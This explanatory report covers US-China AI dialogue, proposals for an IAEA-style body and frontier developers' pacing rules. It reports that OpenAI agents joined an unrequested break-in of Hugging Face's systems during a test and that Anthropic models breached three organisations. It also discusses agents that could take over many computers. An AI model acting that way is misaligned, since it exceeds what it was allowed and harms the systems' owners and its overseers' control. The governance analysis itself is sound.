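| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
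| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The texts match so closely that officials almost certainly settled the wording together and then each substituted their own term. The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to the new term. It said that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

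The difference between the two names probably has no practical effect at present, since the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It would matter in a treaty, because most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and under that definition an incident involving today's models would not count.

Neither text commits the governments to much. They can "exchange views" simply by meeting, and they can establish a channel without ever using it. Xinhua's list also includes a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication, which the two militaries will conclude as soon as possible. That is a separate project, though an AI incident could easily become a military one.

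### What would the channel carry?

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end of the channel.

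Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company gets into an American hospital's network, and the company notices the next day. The September texts do not require the company to tell Beijing, or Beijing to tell Washington. They also set no deadline for a warning and do not specify whether it must name the company, describe the model or explain how to stop the agent. If Washington learned of the intrusion from the hospital, it could object to Beijing's silence but could not cite a rule that Beijing had broken.

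Specialists have suggested how to fill some of these gaps. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. He said each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and wanted both leaders to be told quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

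Some of the most demanding questions about the next round of talks came from the Chinese side. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the two countries to classify risks together and define a severe loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and on what should happen if a government failed to report. Official statements on AI rarely mention such consequences for breach. The account is not the Foreign Ministry, but it cited people close to the Chinese negotiating team, who said there had been too little time in September for specifics.

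Cold War agreements show that a duty to warn can be much more precise. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty specified which incidents to report and how quickly, and it needed no inspectors.

Bessent has described the AI channel in similar terms. He told an American audience in November that it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. His words "serious" and "promptly" do not appear in the September texts.

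### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives three versions of this that are not equivalent: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

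The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. The second and third would do so only if a single strike counted as major, and the third covers only the launch of an operation, not what happens afterwards. All three are wider than the nuclear understanding of 2024, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is involved.

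It is also uncertain whether China would describe the agreement this way. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China promised greater cooperation on AI in its readout. CNA quoted the readout's line about keeping AI under human control. Neither account of the readout mentions military decisions, and both outlets noted that Washington had not yet published its own. That omission does not refute Bessent, who had just returned from the meeting, but so far his statement is the only evidence of the understanding.

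The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from the NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. BigGo Finance's headline, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), made it sound as if the two leaders had settled something. The Reuters version, which the Romanian outlet Realitatea translated in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, is worded slightly differently but has the same meaning.

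That week Trump had also talked to Fox News about moderate regulation, and by 20 November he was promising "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would require, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

Trump has now said that Xi agreed with him on leaving AI alone, on the name "super intelligence" and on guardrails. The Chinese statements quoted here do not confirm any of this. Trump may be passing on real but informal remarks, or he may be mistaking politeness for agreement. In either case, a later American president could not hold Beijing to what Trump reported.

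The governments can produce a joint text when they want one. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin adopted a four-point declaration on subjects including strategic stability, oil products and UN reform. The subjects Realitatea lists do not include AI.

### Has the November exchange taken place?

On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily. United Daily News later reported that the two sides had fixed the next round for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations. It appears to be the only outlet to give that date. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still said the round was due that month.

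It is unclear whether the meeting took place. If it did not, either government could still say it had kept its promise, because the September texts mention only an "exchange" and the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on the 19th.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters' report on the plans covers tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government seems to have announced an AI agreement for Miami. According to the Chinese account of the September summit, military officials want their memorandum "as soon as possible". If that is right, the memorandum may be ready before rules for the AI channel.

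### Military AI in larger forums

Both governments have been less willing to make promises about military AI at meetings with other countries. The most important of these meetings are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, produce political declarations. Governments have held the UN talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one party can block a decision.

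| Occasion | Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | A call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American initiative, 2023 | A political declaration on responsible military use | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly, December 2023 | A resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted for | Abstained |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | A "Blueprint for Action" | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
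| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Another resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted against | Abstained |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | A list of principles | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of these texts would have created a legal duty. The United States went from writing principles to declining them when the president changed, which fits the present administration's dislike of multilateral bodies. Its legal position has changed less. Under Biden too, American officials opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons and argued that the existing laws of war were enough. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and left commanders to decide what was appropriate.

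China says it supports a ban, but it has defined the banned weapons very narrowly. In 2022 it told the UN talks that an unacceptable weapon would be lethal, operate with no human intervention at all, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and be able to evolve beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A drone that found and attacked its own targets would fall outside the definition if it could be switched off.

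China did not endorse the Seoul text, which included a passage on human control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden. He may have disliked other parts of the document, or a forum that two American allies had founded. He may also have preferred to make the promise to the United States, the one country whose promise he wanted in return. China has military reasons to want an American promise. Beijing Review (2026), a state magazine, complained in May that some Americans wanted to deploy nuclear-capable autonomous systems in the Asia-Pacific.

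### Why could both sides accept these promises?

The two governments have made each other the same promises. For years, China has objected to rules that would fix an American lead in place, and the United States has objected to rules that China might influence or evade. A mutual warning system raises neither problem, and neither government has to stop training a model or open a data centre to the other.

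Governments can easily accept these promises because nobody inspects compliance, but that also makes the promises hard to rely on. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose a target, and a military could change the software the day after a visit. The lack of inspection does fairly little harm to the nuclear understanding, since neither government has much reason to break it. But in a war fought with large numbers of drones, both would know that the side that waited for human approval might lose.

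Incident warnings look easy to promise mainly because nobody has defined an incident. A government that reported an escaped AI agent would be admitting that one of its leading companies had lost control of it, and the report might reveal what the model could do. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The first real incident will probably be embarrassing enough to tempt a government to delay reporting it.

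In a discouraging precedent, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, even though the two militaries already had a line for such calls.

Still, staying silent could be worse. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would show that an intrusion by runaway agents was not a deliberate attack. A government in that position has its own reasons to contact the other, regardless of what it has promised.

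### Will they lead to more?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Chan called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, which suggests that Trump could become less willing if the lead shrank.

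Sisson was more hopeful, arguing that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin with how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. In CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts valued the summit for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

Relations worsened in November. Washington tightened its chip restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting, and a scandal over the diversion of Nvidia chips exposed a split in Trump's cabinet. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely because Chinese officials did not know whom to talk to in Washington. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argued that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and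 so had let the United States shape much of it.

Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would go further than a warning channel because it covers companies' conduct before anything goes wrong. It also builds on Bessent's offer to compare testing methods. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first while the federal government was slow, although no American state can make a treaty with China.

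The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Moscow-Washington hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The hotline may not have helped bring about the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into both agreements. The hotline made a smaller contribution later, when leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. An AI channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful in the same way without ever leading to a limit on what either country builds.

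## What did developers mean by an IAEA for superintelligence?

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI proposed something much stronger than Sam Altman or Dario Amodei would request when they addressed the Security Council more than three years later. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Other industry leaders made the same comparison, but they often had a different institution in mind.

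### The agency OpenAI described

The agency would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources, such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also limit how widely they deployed a system and set its level of security. The three founders thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this feasible.

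The real IAEA has fewer powers than the agency OpenAI proposed. National regulators license reactors, and the IAEA cannot order one to close. OpenAI's proposal is closer to the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations for the United States in 1946, under which an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear activities, licensed the others and inspected everyone. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working.

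OpenAI said who would be bound (any project above the threshold, which would seem to include a government's own), what they would have to do, and who would check. The agency could restrict deployment, but the founders did not explain what would happen to a developer that ignored its restrictions or to a country that never joined.

They also gave no figure for the threshold, and Quartz complained that it was unclear which models would be exempt. The IAEA, by contrast, plans its inspections around eight kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for someone to make a bomb.

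OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the new agency's backing, to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year. Alternatively, major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the existing efforts. A growth cap would need an agreed measure of capability, and developers would argue about any measure. They would also have to decide whether the cap covered models that a company trained but didn't release. If it did, a company that reached the limit in March might have to stop training more capable models until the following year. If it covered only releases, the most capable systems could keep improving inside the laboratories.

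The founders argued in the same post that stopping superintelligence would take something like a "global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Their doubts about a ban apply in part to their own proposal, because someone would also have to watch for cheating under a growth cap. A cap is probably easier to police than a permanent ban, since only a few developers are near the frontier at any one time.

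The developers proposed creating the agency in stages. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of what it might one day require, individual countries could then put those requirements into law, and the international body would come "eventually". A company could follow this plan for years without having any legal duty.

### One label, several institutions

Six days before the post appeared, Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman recommended a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself, and independent audits. He was mainly proposing an American regulator, but he mentioned the IAEA as a precedent for doing something similar internationally, which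 may be why The Decoder described the post as repeating his Senate request.

Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, published its own plan three days after OpenAI's. Its president, Brad Smith, wanted governments to license the most capable models and the data centres that ran them. National authorities would have enforced the rules. Microsoft later commissioned essays on what AI governance could learn from other international bodies, including the one for civil aviation, which sets common standards and leaves each country to apply them to its own airlines.

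Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's consumer AI business, proposed a much weaker body in October 2023, when he still ran the start-up Inflection AI. He and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The AI panel would tell governments what the technology could do and where it was heading, but would not regulate anyone. In an essay with the political scientist Ian Bremmer that summer, Suleyman had also called for an arrangement to prevent an arms race between the United States and China, and a board that would respond to dangerous disruptions from AI much as financial authorities respond to a banking crisis.

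Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body like the IAEA alongside other international institutions. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that governments should start with something like the IPCC, then build an international research centre for AI safety like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and perhaps one day add a body like the IAEA to audit systems. By 2025 he was describing a CERN for the final stages of building human-level AI, a monitoring body like the IAEA, and above them a body like the UN through which many countries would decide how to use the technology.

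| Proposal | What the institution would do | Could it stop a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Inspect and test frontier projects, restrict deployment | Yes, if states gave it that power |
| Altman to the Senate, May 2023 | License developers in the United States | Yes, by withdrawing the licence |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | License models and data centres, country by country | Yes, within each country |
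| Suleyman and Schmidt, October 2023 | Assess the evidence for governments | No |
| Hassabis, 2025 | Share research, monitor unsafe projects, decide on uses | Perhaps, depending on the monitor's powers |

A politician who heard that the industry wanted "an IAEA for AI" could therefore have pictured an inspection agency, a research centre or a committee of scientists. The committee is by far the easiest to create, and the UN's scientific panel now does much of what Suleyman and Schmidt asked for. A research centre would be expensive, and it would limit nobody unless governments also stopped companies from competing with it. If they did, Google DeepMind would have to give up its own frontier work or move it into the centre. Hassabis deserves credit for naming a monitoring body separately, since it would be easy to support a CERN for AI without supporting monitoring.

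### Where does the nuclear comparison work?

IAEA inspectors rely heavily on bookkeeping. A plant's operator records how much uranium or plutonium arrives, leaves and remains, and inspectors check the records by weighing, sampling and sealing the material. If someone removes plutonium, the amount at the plant no longer matches the records.

Advanced chips suit this method fairly well. Only a few companies can make them, and a large training run needs many thousands of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could check serial numbers against sales records and look for undeclared data centres.

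An IAEA-style agency could not account for model weights the way the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. A thief can copy a model's weights without leaving anything missing from the inventory. The copy can run on far fewer chips than the developer needed for training. Algorithms are even harder to track, because a researcher can carry an important idea to another company in her head.

Inspectors also cannot tell what chips are computing by counting them. The same data centre can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at enrichment plants, which can make either reactor fuel or material for weapons, but they can swab surfaces to find out how highly the uranium was enriched. A dangerous capability in a model leaves no such trace. Inspectors would have to examine training records or test the model itself, and developers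 would worry about their secrets. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) makes the related point that outsiders can see little of what happens inside the data centres where companies train frontier models.

The threshold would also be unstable. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, while the cost of building a given AI capability falls every year, as OpenAI acknowledged when it explained why superintelligence would be hard to stop. If governments set the threshold at a fixed amount of computing power, developers could build equally dangerous models below it after a few years. Governments could lower the threshold, but it would then cover the smaller companies and open-source projects that OpenAI wanted to exempt.

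The IAEA also depends on the consent of states. North Korea left the agency in 1994, as Quartz pointed out when OpenAI made its proposal, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Nuclear technology is spreading much more slowly than AI, yet in 2019 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that its spread, along with budget cuts, was making it hard for the agency to keep up with inspections.

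A more basic difficulty for AI is that the United States and China are among the five states that the NPT does not require to accept safeguards. If governments copied the nuclear system faithfully, they would exempt the two countries where almost all frontier developers work. OpenAI's phrase "any effort" implies that nobody would be exempt, so its agency would have needed a kind of consent that neither country has ever given the IAEA.

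The United States and the Soviet Union helped set up the IAEA while both were enlarging their arsenals, and Altman has used this history to argue that rivals can govern a dangerous technology. But they cooperated mostly to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. A similar bargain on AI might appeal to Washington and Beijing, and it would leave their own developers free to continue.

### Were distant rules a way to avoid nearer ones?

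Some critics suspected that AI companies discussed future superintelligence to draw attention away from their present conduct. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues had made the general argument in March 2023, in reply to an open letter asking for a pause in training. They wanted regulators to address harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. Critics could also point to what Altman said two days after OpenAI proposed its agency, that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the remark within the week.

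OpenAI thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that licences and audits would be too burdensome for those systems. It also warned against weakening the rules for superintelligence by applying similar standards to much less capable models. On the day of publication, Altman added in a post reproduced by CriptoTendencias that regulation must not "constrain AI below a high capability threshold". This position is coherent, because a university that trains a small model does not need an international inspector, and a young agency that had to examine thousands of harmless systems might miss a dangerous one.

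The weakness is that the models OpenAI was selling remained exempt for years, although they became far more capable. In May 2025 Altman, who had suggested licences two years earlier, told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before developers released powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. A licence to operate differs slightly from approval for each release, but both let an official refuse in advance, and he had plainly become less willing to accept that.

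OpenAI drew the distinction again in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025). It argued that most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of current technology should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". It said that if superintelligence arrived faster than society could adapt, ordinary regulation might not help much, and companies would probably need to work closely with the governments of several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. OpenAI did not mention an inspectorate. It used building codes as an analogy for the standards that leading laboratories might agree among themselves, and cybersecurity, a field no single institution runs, as an analogy for the wider defences society would need.

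OpenAI's position changed again on 9 September 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety rules on the "handful" of laboratories that build the most capable systems. Startups and researchers far from the frontier would still be exempt, but OpenAI would not. The criticism that the company talks about distant global rules instead of domestic ones therefore fits 2023 to 2025 much better than it does now.

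### From an agency to common standards

Altman returned to the nuclear comparison at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He also said the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), and singled out its ability to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. He did not mention inspections, audits or limits on deployment, so he could have meant the kind of agency proposed in 2023 or only a place for governments to coordinate in a crisis.

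He was more specific in the Financial Times in July 2026, where he proposed an American-led forum that would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". He said it could govern the laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. He modelled it on the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards. According to SiliconANGLE, the idea came out of talks between AI executives and world leaders at that summer's G7 summit in France.

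This plan does penalize countries that break the rules, by cutting off their access to American models. The offer of access resembles the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology. Losing it could hurt a country that has no models of its own, though less if the country could download a good open one. It would do little to China. OpenAI also could not impose the penalty alone, because the US government increasingly decides who may use frontier models. In June, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models temporarily.

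Amodei preferred rules closer to those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft design before airlines may fly it. Such a regulator would probably have to approve models in advance, which Altman had opposed in 2025. Analysts at Brookings thought the G7 should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

In September Lehane called for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop. On 21 September, two days before Altman spoke at the UN, OpenAI published a more detailed proposal. Governments would develop standards through their AI safety institutes, with a centre in the US Commerce Department in the main role. They would also share a system for classifying incidents. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new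 ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that the system would cover failures during testing as well as after release.

OpenAI also said that pacing was "not about maintaining a predetermined speed" but about keeping alignment research, and the use of that research, ahead of capabilities, as reported in The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). This in effect abandoned its 2023 suggestion of a yearly growth cap, which is a predetermined speed. The new test makes more sense technically, because a fixed rate could be too fast in some years and needlessly slow in others. But it is harder for an outsider to apply. An inspector could find that a company had exceeded an agreed limit, but deciding whether alignment research is "ahead" takes judgement, and the companies currently make that judgement themselves.

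OpenAI's domestic request became stricter in 2026, but its international one became milder than in 2023, even though Altman thought superintelligence was much closer. Perhaps he has concluded that governments will accept only standards for now. He may also think that an agency would develop from those standards later, as the 2023 post anticipated.

### What did the two executives ask the Security Council for?

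On 23 September, Amodei called for common standards for testing models, stronger systems for evaluation and verification, international reporting of serious safety incidents, and agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported that the tests would cover both misuse and loss of control.

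The proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would add little for governments, because the Biological Weapons Convention already covers weapons developed by any method. A new agreement would matter more if it required governments to make AI companies test their models for this danger and block dangerous requests. Amodei's other proposals are closer to this, although he does not seem to have said what should happen to a company whose model failed.

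Altman asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators. The standards should not protect established companies from competition, and should work for both open and closed models, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). He asked for incident reports two months after OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and whose co-founder also briefed the Council.

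Altman's most demanding remark was that companies should not train models unless they could make a strong case that the models would stay under human control. He also called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, this would end most frontier development, since no developer can show that the risk is zero, and he presumably did not mean that. Requiring a strong case is more practical, but it is a voluntary commitment if the company judges its own case. If a regulator judges it, the company needs permission before it begins training, which is an earlier and stricter check than the approval before release that Altman had called disastrous.

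Neither man appears to have asked the Council for an agency that could inspect laboratories or restrict what they deployed. Trump's speech the day before gave them an obvious tactical reason not to. Altman instead said that countries that compete and dislike each other had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology", The Korea Times reported.

Yoshua Bengio, who spoke before them, told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices". Altman partly agreed. According to ABC News, he said that OpenAI did not believe it was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down on its own before. If he is right, OpenAI can restrain itself without an international agreement. It would need one to restrain competitors unwilling to slow down, and common standards could do that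 only if governments enforced them.

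## Which limits do frontier developers accept now, and on what conditions?

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had asked them to. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The damage was small, but the heads of both companies now ask for stricter limits than they did a year earlier.

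More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked first, in an open letter that July called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research and development through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Fortune (2026) reported that this meant tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The employees were asking for the means to slow down, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown, and their signatures did not commit their employers.

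### How did Anthropic come to ask for binding law?

Anthropic now asks governments for much stricter rules than it did in early 2025. After the Paris summit that February, it wanted governments to make companies publish their safety plans, though officials would have had no power to rule a plan too weak. It also wanted governments to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own.

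Transparency was still central to Amodei's policy a year later. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described humanity as entering a dangerous rite of passage and warned against treating the risks in a "quasi-religious way". He proposed research into safe AI, transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China, according to Semafor.

Amodei changed his mind about transparency in June 2026. By then Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had proved very good at finding ways into computer systems. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become definite enough for "more serious and binding regulation", and he wanted rules like those for certifying aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could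 then block or reverse a release.

Anthropic published a legislative framework with the June essay. It would apply to developers that train a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (calculations) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

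Critics have attacked the computing threshold of 10^25 operations. One, quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), pointed out that current frontier models take about 10^27, a hundred times more, and that sample legislation Anthropic had circulated in Congress used 10^25. California and New York use 10^26. The critic is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, but under the June framework a start-up that crossed that threshold would still be exempt unless it also had very large revenue or spending.

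In June Amodei wanted officials to be able to stop a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) worried about what happens before a release, for two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

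Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argues that now an extra year or two before the most dangerous capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to study and align their models.

He proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

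The second step needs governments because competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei wanted limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

### The five principles

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined an American law that would turn much of this into binding duties. It has five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air both summarise:

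1. A company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before it started training the model or using it internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test and audit these models. Officials could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, following a procedure set out in law.
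3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as some banks have supervisors working on their premises. The evaluators could be officials or licensed private staff.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it used a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The responsible agency could lengthen the wait.
5. An agency would set levels of capability and the safety and security standards that go with them. It could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a level without meeting its standards, even if no disaster looked imminent.

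These principles cover points that most statements about AI governance leave open. They would bind frontier developers, require specific conduct, provide for inspectors, and let officials stop a company that falls short. Amodei has not written a bill, so he has yet to define "significantly more capable" or "unacceptable". Congress would also have to set the size of the fines.

The biggest change since June is extending the power to block releases so that it also covers training. Under a law that covered only releases, a company could build a dangerous system, keep it inside the laboratory and use it to design the next one. Chinese law and the Council of Europe's convention mostly do not regulate this internal work.

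Amodei prefers blocking to a fixed cap on computing power. With blocking, a regulator could respond to what a model can do, however few chips it took to train. But counting chips is easier than judging capabilities, and a company might dispute a regulator's test results for months. Judging capabilities would be harder still under an international agreement, because American and Chinese officials would both have to accept the result.

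He also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed both points in his newsletter, thezvi, but doubted that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not game. He thought the major laboratories already tested their models before release, so a testing requirement would change little unless failing the tests had consequences.

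The conservative site Hot Air was hostile to the whole plan. Its columnist argued that private evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so Anthropic would in effect be choosing its rivals' inspectors. The columnist overstated this, since Amodei would also let government employees do the evaluations. But few people outside the companies have the skills, and those who do often know one another, so a law would need rules on who pays the evaluators and where they may have worked before.

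### What has Anthropic limited on its own?

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it can use the model for security and safety work once staff have confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei called the measure an experiment and said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

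Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment. Smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic would postpone the training again if its safeguards were still inadequate in January. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others.

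According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wrote that no security incident had caused the delay. Some readers doubted that safety was the reason, and one post that Hot Air reproduced suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting this as restraint. There is no evidence for that, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out because they never saw the original schedule. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they had full access and permission to publish their findings.

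Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait almost absurdly small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. He wants the car to stop, and after reading the second essay he thought 85 would have been a better comparison than 50.

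Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waits to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

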